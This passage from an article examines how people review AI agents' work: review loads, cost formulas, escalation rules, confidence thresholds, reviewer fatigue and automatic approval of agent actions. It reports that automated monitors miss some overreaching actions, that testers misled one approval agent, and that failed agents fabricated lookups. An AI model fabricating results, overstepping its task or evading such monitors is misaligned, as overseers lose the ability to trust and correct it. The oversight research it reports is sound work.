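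The study reports human review as percentages. Applying them to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With at least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month both before and after, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. AI review tools made up for much of the missing human review, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

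A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the review was careless. But the waiting times also suggest that the company ran short of reviewers' attention. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more changes skipped the slow review queue. According to He and colleagues, the company routed work around human review instead of reviewing faster.

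The study found no clear sign that more bad code got through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which the study calls essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code repository, after adjusting for how busy they were.

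These numbers are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had begun shipping many changes that visibly broke the product, developers would probably have undone more of them. However, reverts don't capture defects that nobody has noticed or traced to a particular change, or bugs that developers fix with a new pull request. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. The steepest growth also came near the end of the study, so faults that take a year to surface would be missing.

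He and colleagues studied one company with generous AI budgets, but similar signs appear in open-source projects, whose maintainers usually can't hire another reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. It found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Among people the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

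Review can also change as the volume of work grows. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and people often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently. Some companies have given up human review of code altogether, which removes the queue but means that no person has reviewed the work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

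### When review costs more than it saves

Even a reviewer who is free has other things to do, so it's worth asking when her time is well spent. Let *M* be the minutes the agent takes, *R* the minutes a review takes, *H* the minutes a person would need to do the job herself, and *w* the probability that the agent succeeds. If the person redoes every job that fails review, then:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

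This is less than *H* only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. Suppose the agent needs 5 minutes for the supplier list, the review takes 40, and the office manager would need 240 to make the list by hand. Using the agent saves time if it succeeds more than 45/240, or 18.75%, of the time. The threshold is low because checking this list is much quicker than making it. If a proper check meant opening all forty suppliers' pages and took 160 minutes, the agent would have to succeed about 69% of the time.

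In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made the same calculation with measured times, using tasks they collected from professionals in 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks in the calculation, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess an AI model's attempt. They counted an attempt as a success if the expert preferred it to a human professional's work. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have slowed people to 0.87 times their normal speed. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time and would have sped them up to 1.12 times their normal speed.

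These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably save more time, but the time spent on review limits the savings. Even if a model as fast as GPT-5 succeeded every time, a person who still spent 109 minutes on each review would work at most about 3.6 times as fast as without the model. The success measure was also strict, since a usable result counted as a failure if the human's version was better. Experts who later examined GPT-5's losing attempts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar".

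A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a reviewer who misses nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields. In fact, careless review makes the result look *better*, since every missed fault saves someone the trouble of redoing the job. To correct this, let *s* be the catch rate, as before, and let *L* be the cost of a fault that gets through, measured in minutes of work:

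expected cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × (*s* × *H* + (1 − *s*) × *L*)

Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of supplier lists and the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones. With the times above, the expected total time is 73.8 + 0.08*L* minutes with review and 5 + 0.2*L* without it, where *L* is the number of minutes lost to a missed fault. Doing the job by hand takes 240 minutes, if we assume that the person makes no mistakes. Review is then the fastest option only if a missed fault wastes between about 10 and 35 hours of work. If it wastes less, the manager would do better to use the list unchecked and deal with the occasional problem. If it wastes more, she should make the list herself or find a better reviewer. I made up the inputs, so the exact numbers will vary, but with an imperfect reviewer there will generally be some level of risk at which review is no longer enough.

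Businesses are starting to see the cost of review in their budgets. An executive at the database company MongoDB writes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that the consulting firm McKinsey found human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. McKinsey's own wording in *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) is looser. It says that tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, "frequently" account for 20–25% of the variable cost of such an agent, and gives 70–75% for oversight. It doesn't name a bank or explain how McKinsey arrived at the range. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

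If the range is roughly right, halving the cost of oversight would cut the variable cost by more than a third, compared with only 10–13% for halving the price of tokens. But using agents can save money even when oversight is a large share of the cost. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people provide oversight, and the total cost per customer falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

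### What happens when nobody answers

The developer of an agent has to decide in advance what it should do if it asks for a review and gets no answer. There are four common-sense options:

| The agent | Risk of delivering a fault | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | None until someone answers | The result may be late or out of date |
| Stops with an error after a time limit | None from the unanswered item | Correct work fails too, and someone has to restart it |
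| Cancels the whole job | None from the steps it hasn't taken | Earlier actions may remain half finished |
| Proceeds as if someone had approved | Any fault in the item gets through | The records may show a review that never happened |

Apache Airflow, a free program that companies use to schedule data-processing jobs, lets developers limit how long a job waits for a reviewer. According to its *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, the job fails if the limit runs out, and it can wait indefinitely if the developer sets no limit. The limit covers all rounds of review together, so if a reviewer asks for changes 25 minutes into a 30-minute limit, the agent has to revise its work and she has to review it again in the remaining five minutes.

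In this system, each job that waits for a reviewer keeps its worker slot, one of a limited number of places where jobs can run. If a company has 16 slots and 16 reviews go unanswered over lunch, no other job can run, even one that needs no review.

Canceling can also go wrong. If the supplier agent has already sent quote requests to twenty firms when it cancels, those firms will still reply, and the office manager may not know why.

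In the earlier example, a firm's reviewers catch 30 of the 50 faulty jobs among the 200 they receive, and the firm delivers 70 faulty jobs in total. If one review request in five gets no answer, spread evenly over correct and faulty work, 40 jobs go unreviewed, 10 of them faulty. If the agents proceed anyway, the reviewers catch only 24 faulty jobs and the firm delivers 76. If the agents stop or cancel instead, the firm delivers 66 faulty jobs but also fails to deliver 30 correct ones. If the agents proceed and the software records silence as approval, the firm's records will show 200 human reviews, although people did only 160.

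## Which work should go to a reviewer

The third premise is that the reviewer receives the faulty work. In the running example, people received 200 of the 1,000 jobs, including 50 of the 100 faulty ones. A random 200 would have included about 20 faulty jobs, so the rule sent people about 2.5 times as many faulty jobs as random selection would have.

If a person reviewed every job, they would see all 100 faulty ones. But a firm with time for only 200 reviews would either build up a queue or spend a fifth as long on each job, which would probably lower the catch rate. It therefore needs an escalation rule to choose which jobs to review. Common rules select jobs by category, by the machine's confidence, or at random.

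### Which errors each rule misses

Under a category rule, a person reviews every action of certain kinds, such as payments, deletions and emails to people outside the firm. The rule applies however sure the agent is, so it suits actions that nobody can undo. But someone has to list the kinds of action in advance, and an unlisted action can do the same harm as a listed one. For example, overwriting a spreadsheet with a blank one loses as much data as deleting it.

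A confidence rule, like the *p* < τ test in the first section, sends work to a reviewer when its score is low. The score may be the agent's stated confidence in its own answer, as a percentage, or a grade from a second model. The rule can pick out the one blurry price list among forty, but it fails when the agent is confident in a wrong answer.

A random sample treats all faults alike. If reviewers sample a fifth of the jobs, they'll receive about a fifth of each kind of fault. Here is how the three rules would handle four faults in the supplier job:

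| Fault | Category rule (emails) | Confidence rule | Random 20% of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent addresses the email to the wrong Murphy | Sent to a person | Missed if the agent is sure | 1 in 5 |
| The agent guesses a price from a blurry scan | Missed, unless the person opens the attachment | Sent to a person | 1 in 5 |
| The agent copies a clearly printed price per hundred boxes as a price per box | Missed, unless the person opens the attachment | Missed | 1 in 5 |
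| The agent never scrolls down to the last three suppliers | Missed, unless the person opens the attachment | Missed | 1 in 5 |

In the third row, the agent might report 99% confidence because it read every digit correctly. If only jobs below 90% confidence go to a reviewer, the error gets through. Raising the threshold to 99.5% would catch it, but would probably also send reviewers nearly every correct job.

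Sending a reviewer only the work that an agent or tool flags doesn't work much better. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs, so this rule would have missed over two thirds of the failures. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and usually no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues suggest independent judges that read this unused evidence. That seems sensible, but they studied only failures, so we don't know how many false alarms such a judge would raise on successful runs.

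The rules miss different faults, so a firm can combine them. Suppose it reviews every outgoing email, every job with less than 90% confidence, and a random 5% of the rest. If the email and confidence rules together select the 200 jobs from before, the sample adds 40 of the other 800, of which two or three are faulty on average. That raises *q* only from 50% to about 52.5%, but the sample is still worth the effort because it lets the firm estimate how many faults the other two rules miss.

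Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, though. If one job in 1,000 contains a ruinous mistake that the other rules miss, a 5% sample will include about one such job for every 20,000 jobs done.

### Why accuracy doesn't predict the review load

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate agents need less review, using 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It then returned a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers worked out what would happen if verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a clinician.

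The share of correct results depends on both groups of cases:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

No clinician reviewed anything in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right verdict 90% of the time. For each system they picked a threshold on half of the cases, then checked on the other half whether they could be 95% confident that reliability was at least 76%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy came out quite differently:

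| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| How often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Share of cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of cases accepted without review | about 78% | about 84% |
| Share of wrong answers sent to review | about 51% | about 58% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

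The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, assuming that each system was equally accurate on both halves of the cases. The second row gives AUROC, a standard measure of how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 50% would mean that confidence is useless for choosing cases.

Sonnet 5 made about as many mistakes as GPT-5.4, but its mistakes were more concentrated among its low-confidence answers. A clinician who reads the 296 low-confidence audits among its 1,000 would see more wrong answers than one who reads GPT-5.4's 392. Even Sonnet 5's confidence is a weak guide, because roughly 11% of all its verdicts were wrong but confident enough to skip review. It was still far better than picking cases at random, which would have required reviewers to read about 75% of them to reach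 the same reliability.

The exact gap in review load, 9.6 percentage points, is less solid than the general finding. Agents tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which leaves few possible thresholds, so a system can overshoot the target by a lot. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for only 33.9%. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person.

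Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). This is better evidence than a comparison of any two systems, but 16 systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

The result also depends on how often reviewers are assumed to succeed, since no clinicians took part. With the thresholds in the table, Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76% target if review succeeded only 68% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 would need reviewers who succeed at least 80.5% of the time. Because the reviewers are assumed to be right 90% of the time, no threshold could bring any of these systems above 90%. A hospital that wants to reach 95% would need better reviewers as well as a better agent.

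### Testing a rule before relying on it

So a firm can't tell from an agent's accuracy, or from its confidence, whether a particular threshold is safe. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a way to find out by testing. Their method covers work in which one model produces an answer and another checks it:

1. The generator, a language model, answers a question. A second model, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback.
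2. If the score reaches a threshold, the software releases the answer. Otherwise the generator tries again, up to a limit on attempts. If no attempt passes, a human expert takes over. Each combination of a threshold and a limit is a candidate rule.
3. Before using any rule, the firm runs pilot tasks. The software picks a threshold at random for each task, and an expert judges whether the first answer that passes it is right.
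4. For each candidate, the firm runs a binomial test, which gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were right at the firm's limit. A very small probability is evidence that the true rate is lower.
5. The firm corrects for having tested many rules, which makes each one harder to approve.
6. Of the approved rules, the firm picks the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If it approves none, experts keep handling everything.

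One judgment can apply to several rules. If an answer first passes on the third attempt, every rule with the same threshold and a limit of three or more attempts would have released that answer.

To see how the test works, suppose the office manager has a single rule and wants to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. If the rate were exactly 5%, the probability of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.95 to the power of *n*. That is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, so 59 evaluations with no error are enough. If she allows for one error, she needs 93, because the probability of at most one error is then:

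0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.04998

She has to choose between 59 and 93 answers before she starts. If she plans for 59 and extends to 93 whenever she sees one error, a rule with a true error rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing. The shorter test can also fail good rules. A rule that is wrong only 1.2% of the time has about an even chance of failing, because one error in 59 answers is enough to fail it.

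Without the correction, a firm that tests enough bad rules will eventually approve one by chance. If it ran 30 independent tests on rules with a 5% error rate, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of approving at least one would be 79%. Cho and Sun use a version of Holm's method, a standard correction from 1979 that tests the rules in order, starting with the strongest evidence, and stops at the first failure. In their study, it kept the chance of approving any bad rule to at most 10%. With 30 candidates, 88 error-free evaluations guarantee approval for a rule that allows ten attempts, compared with 45 for a single rule tested alone at the same confidence.

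### What the financial-question study found

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and up to ten attempts. A typical question asks for the growth of one kind of sales in the year when another kind was highest. On the questions set aside for calibration, revision raised the share of right answers from 54% on the first attempt to 89% on the tenth. Releasing all the tenth-attempt answers would still have broken the 5% error limit.

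The method automated an average of 2.50% of the test questions with 1,000 expert evaluations and 24.17% with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

This increase came mostly from having enough evidence to approve a rule that had been good all along, not from the software gradually taking on harder questions. The rule allows ten attempts, requires a perfect verifier score, and automates 25% of questions. Cho and Sun repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of evaluations. With 1,000 evaluations, they approved the rule in 3 repetitions and sent everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000, they approved it in 29.

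The 1.20% error rate is also uncertain because it comes from a single set of 1,000 test questions. The approved rule released answers to 250 of them, and 3 were wrong. From sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25% to 3.5%, which is still below the limit.

The approved rule needed thousands of evaluations in total because few of them were relevant to it. The two looser thresholds passed most answers, so probably no more than 13% of the expert judgments concerned answers with a perfect score. A rule also needs more evidence the closer it is to the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, a rule 5 percentage points below the limit needed 600 evaluations, and one 1 point below needed 16,300.

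Doing 5,000 evaluations would take the office manager's firm a lot of time. If each one takes as long as handling a question by hand, a rule that automates a quarter of the work has to process 20,000 further questions to make up that time. That could suit a bank that regularly handles similar questions, but the manager who needs a supplier list twice a year should just check it.

The study also shows that a verifier can repeatedly give wrong answers high scores. Cho and Sun compared their method with a rule that releases an answer once the verifier has given it several high scores in a row. Even when the rule required five consecutive scores of at least 0.95, 5.72% of the released answers were wrong. Looser versions had error rates of up to 8.17%. Rerunning the same verifier didn't help much with mistakes it kept missing.

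On a harder subset of 1,676 questions, the method approved nothing at the 5% error limit, even with 800 evaluations. The best candidate had an observed error rate of only 1.48%, but there wasn't enough evidence to rule out a true rate above 5%, so a cautious method should withhold approval.

The guarantee has two conditions. One is that the expert's judgment counts as the truth. If the expert misses 40% of errors, like the auditor in the first section, a rule that is really wrong 8% of the time will probably pass the 5% test, given enough evaluations. Experts do miss errors in practice, but the study avoided this problem by using corrected benchmark answers instead of live expert judgments. Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine, which an office can't do as easily with its ambiguous jobs.

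The other condition is that the generator, the verifier and the mix of tasks stay the same after calibration. If the AI company replaces the model, or the firm starts asking about insurance contracts, the old evaluations no longer support the rule. AI companies often update their models every few months, so a firm might have to repeat the pilot before the previous one has paid for itself.

### When sending more work makes review worse

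Both studies so far assume the reviewer performs equally well however much work she receives. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) drops that assumption in a simulation. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately tricky, and labeled 83 as dangerous enough to be blocked or to need a person's approval. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

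The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews, where *C* is her capacity. After that, her reliability falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a floor of 0.2:

reliability at review *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If *C* is 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onward. Each harmless action the software sends her pushes later actions back one place. If a dangerous action moves from 44th to 45th, her chance of catching it drops by two percentage points.

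Turan tried different thresholds and recorded how many dangerous actions got through, either because nobody reviewed them or because the tired reviewer approved them:

| Capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

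For *C* = 25, reviewing everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with 35 at the best rate. The best rate still requires about 80 reviews, more than three times the reviewer's capacity. A tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer, as long as the extra reviews don't make her miss too many dangerous actions that she would have caught when less tired.

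The usual way of weighing errors ignores reviewer fatigue, so it leads to a different answer. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm and 50 to letting through one of the worst actions. If an action is either harmless or one of the worst, these penalties justify sending it to a perfect reviewer once the chance of the worst exceeds 2%. With penalties like these, his software's total penalty was lowest when it escalated almost everything.

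These percentages shouldn't guide staffing. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and he says that assumption directly implies a best rate below 100%. The reviewer in his formula starts out perfect, which no real person does, and can't recover after a break. Turan alone also decided which actions were dangerous.

To test how debatable his labels were, he gave the 125 actions to three language models acting as reviewers, which he had told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't tell us how much real reviewers would disagree. The simulation is still useful as a logical argument that a firm can't assume escalating more work is safer unless it knows how its reviewers' catch rate changes with their workload.

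### Software that approves routine actions

Makers of coding agents have started to remove most approval prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. OpenAI introduced a similar option for Codex in April.

Agent products generally combine fixed rules with a model's judgment to decide which actions need review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the rules first allow file reads and other actions that can't change anything, along with edits inside the user's project. A model then judges everything else, such as shell commands and requests to outside websites. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The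 software asks a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

In OpenAI's version, the coding agent can work without permission inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a second agent decides whether to allow actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the second agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the coding agent found another way, and after the other three it asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 actions instead of 3.

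The makers have published these error rates:

| Maker | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 trials with a planted dangerous command | Missed 11% |
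| OpenAI | Sample of real requests that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| OpenAI | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping its task | Missed 9.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most informative of these figures for ordinary use because it comes from real mistakes. But it is based on about 9 misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the pull request's history.

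Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the source of the planted-command test, reports that paid testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the software caught 89%. The testers did worse later in a session. This probably means that automatic approval is safer than having a user approve prompts without reading them. But the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the software. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

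OpenAI also warns against treating its software as a guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the second agent into approving commands, and that agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

Both products check for dangerous or unauthorized actions, which are only some of the faults that matter in office work. If the supplier agent writes a wrong price into a spreadsheet that it has permission to edit, neither check is meant to stop it. The error rates in the table don't measure how often the office manager's list will be wrong.

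Automatic approval could still help a reviewer if it frees up time for work that people judge more carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some users who rejected plans may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but users were still more willing to object to a plan than to a single command.

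## Reviewing a task in steps or as a whole

If the escalation rule works and the faulty job reaches a reviewer, she can check it piece by piece or all at once. Task decomposition for review means dividing a task into parts that a person can judge separately. The supplier job divides easily into finding a supplier's page, reading the price, converting it to a price per box and filling in the row. A reviewer can judge the conversion without knowing how the agent found the page.

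How well this works depends on the kind of error. If the agent types 0.46 where the supplier's page has 0.64, that is a within-step error, and anyone who sees both the page and the cell can find it. Now suppose purchasing also asks which of two shortlisted suppliers is larger, so the agent copies each firm's revenue from its annual report. One firm counts delivery charges as revenue and the other doesn't. A reviewer who checks the figures one at a time will pass both, because each matches its source, but the comparison will be wrong. This is a cross-step error, which a reviewer can find only by looking at two or more steps together.

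In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to check finished jobs, one of which contained an error of this kind. The agent was supposed to add only new reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out the old ones. None of the five participants who used the ordinary chat window found the error, and only two of the six who also had a diagram of the agent's steps found it. The groups are tiny, but the result makes sense because the reading step and the writing step each looked normal.

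### Ten steps at 98% each

Take a task of ten steps, each of which the agent gets right 98% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the result, the share of tasks that come out right without review is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 81.7%

Now let a reviewer check every step before the agent goes on, and let her catch 80% of errors. Only a fifth of the 2% gets past her, so each step is right 99.6% of the time:

0.996¹⁰ ≈ 96.1%

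This assumes that every error is visible within its step. If a third of them are cross-step errors, she catches 80% of the other two thirds, which is about 53% of all errors:

(1 − 0.02 × (1 − 0.8 × 2/3))¹⁰ ≈ 91.0%

Alternatively, she could look only once, at the finished result, and catch 60% of the failed tasks:

0.817 + 0.6 × 0.183 ≈ 92.7%

So a single final check with a lower catch rate can catch more errors than ten step checks. With these catch rates, the step checks catch more only if fewer than about 22% of errors are cross-step.

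The final check may also take less time. Say a step check takes 3 minutes and a final check takes 15:

| Scheme | Tasks right | Review time per task | Review time per extra correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 81.7% | 0 | |
| Step checks, all errors visible within a step | 96.1% | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Step checks, a third of errors not visible | 91.0% | 30 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| One final check | 92.7% | 15 minutes | 2.3 hours |

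The times are only illustrative. If a step check took 90 seconds, the two schemes would need equal time. A final check that retraces all ten steps could easily take longer than the step checks. Repairs also add time. In the last two rows, the reviewer finds about one error for every nine tasks, but after a final check she also has to work out which step went wrong. If that and the rework take an extra half hour, they add about three minutes to the average task.

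The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in difficult tasks, more tasks succeed at the same average accuracy per step. For example, if a tenth of tasks have a 20% error rate at each step and the rest have none, the agent still gets 98% of steps right, but about 91% of tasks succeed without review. A firm that knows only its agent's average accuracy per step therefore can't work out how many finished tasks are wrong.

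The calculation also omits false alarms, which build up faster when a reviewer checks each step. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, about 40% of faultless ten-step tasks will be stopped at least once, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. The agent then redoes correct work and may get it wrong the next time.

### Where errors enter and when they show

In practice, the errors that ruin long tasks seem to come early, whereas the example gives every step the same chance of error. Wang and colleagues had a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each of their 95 failed runs in full and record the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Most of the runs involved answering questions with web searches and code. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, which would be the second step of ten. About 42% of the mistakes were wrong decisions made despite adequate information,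 and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup the agent had never done.

No person checked a sample of Claude's annotations, but 88 of the runs already had human labels of the decisive mistake. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 52 of those runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption and the agent acted on it at the labeled step.

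Wang and colleagues also report a median gap of 67% of the run between the mistake and its symptom. This figure partly reflects how they define the symptom, which they date to the moment when the agent delivers its failed answer or the run ends. An early error therefore has a long gap even if a careful reader could have seen it at once.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a better measure of how long errors stay hidden. The researchers studied agents that operate desktop applications, and built long jobs by joining shorter ones so that each one's output became the next one's input. They knew the correct value at every step, so they could find where a failed run first went wrong by comparing that value with what the agent did. They also recorded the first step at which the error became explicit, and human annotators verified both points.

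Their test set contains 619 failures by six agents, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The error became explicit a median of 17 steps after it occurred, and in 78.1% of cases at least three steps after. It became explicit in 602 of the failures, but in 361 of those only at the final step. Of the root causes, 57.3% were planning or perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year or misreading a quantity and then using it in an order. Only 19.1% were execution errors, such as a wrong click.

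Software agents seem to fail in a similar way. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) manually annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents, totaling more than 63,000 steps. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

These results probably overstate how long a typical error lasts. Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues traced the errors behind failed runs, so a mistake that the agent noticed and fixed two steps later doesn't count. Hu and colleagues also deliberately chose jobs in which a wrong value affects later results. Fewer values depend on each other in a spreadsheet of forty unrelated suppliers, where a wrong price in row 6 needn't affect row 7.

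For a reviewer, it matters whether the error was visible when the agent made it. In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trace contained evidence against the mistake, but in only 32 was that evidence already there when the agent made the mistake. If these proportions held for office work, a reviewer who saw only the record up to the faulty step would have a chance of catching the error in about a third of failures, and one who looked again later would have a chance in about 70%. She could do better by opening sources the agent never looked at.

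Once an error is found, someone still has to repair it. The agent responded in 34 of the 95 runs, usually with a new plan or another try, but no response fully removed the error. Often the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. Hu and colleagues let agents resume their own failed jobs without telling them that anything was wrong. Averaged across agents, the completion rate was 15.6% when the agents recognized a problem and 12.2% when they didn't. A reviewer who points to the exact cell and gives the right value should get better results than that. But if a quarter of repairs fail, the 91.0% for step checks in the ten-step example drops to 88.6%, and the 92.7% for the final check drops to 89.9%.

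### When to stop the agent and ask

Reviewers have reason to check early and often, because agents can make errors early in a task and an error discovered late is likely to do damage. But each check interrupts someone, and a person who has to confirm every click may stop reading what she confirms. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried to find the best compromise.

They began by watching eight people use three commercial or open-source agents for jobs such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One participant said about having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". To handle errors, most participants looked at the result, went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work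 from there.

Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. For every possible pair of checkpoints, it adds up the time to confirm the result and, weighted by the probability of an error at each step in between, the time to find the error and redo the steps after it. A computer starts from the end of the task and works backward to find the best schedule. If all steps are alike and errors are rare, the answer is close to a simple formula:

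steps between checks ≈ √(2*k* / (*e* × (*d* + *r*)))

Here *k* is the time a person needs at a checkpoint, *e* is the error rate per step, *d* is the time to inspect one step when looking for a mistake, and *r* is the time the agent needs to redo a step. Suppose *k* is 30 seconds, *d* is 10 and *r* is 20. An agent that gets 12.5% of steps wrong should stop for a check about every four steps. At an error rate of 2%, it should stop every ten, so in the ten-step example a single check at the end would be quickest. Because of the square root, cutting the error rate to a quarter only doubles the distance between checks.

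To test the full model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the model assumed the agent got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, depending on the task. Everyone supervised each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end.

The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The benefit depended heavily on where the error was:

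| Position of the error | Change in total time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because participants only had to think about the most recent steps. This is good evidence that people judge smaller pieces faster, but it doesn't show that they judge them more accurately.

The 13.5% saving applies to tasks in which something goes wrong, because the study paired trials that had an error in the same place and gave each participant only one extra trial without an error. In a task without errors, additional checks can only add time. With agents that get 98% of steps right, more than four tasks in five would have no error, although the model would also schedule fewer checks for such agents.

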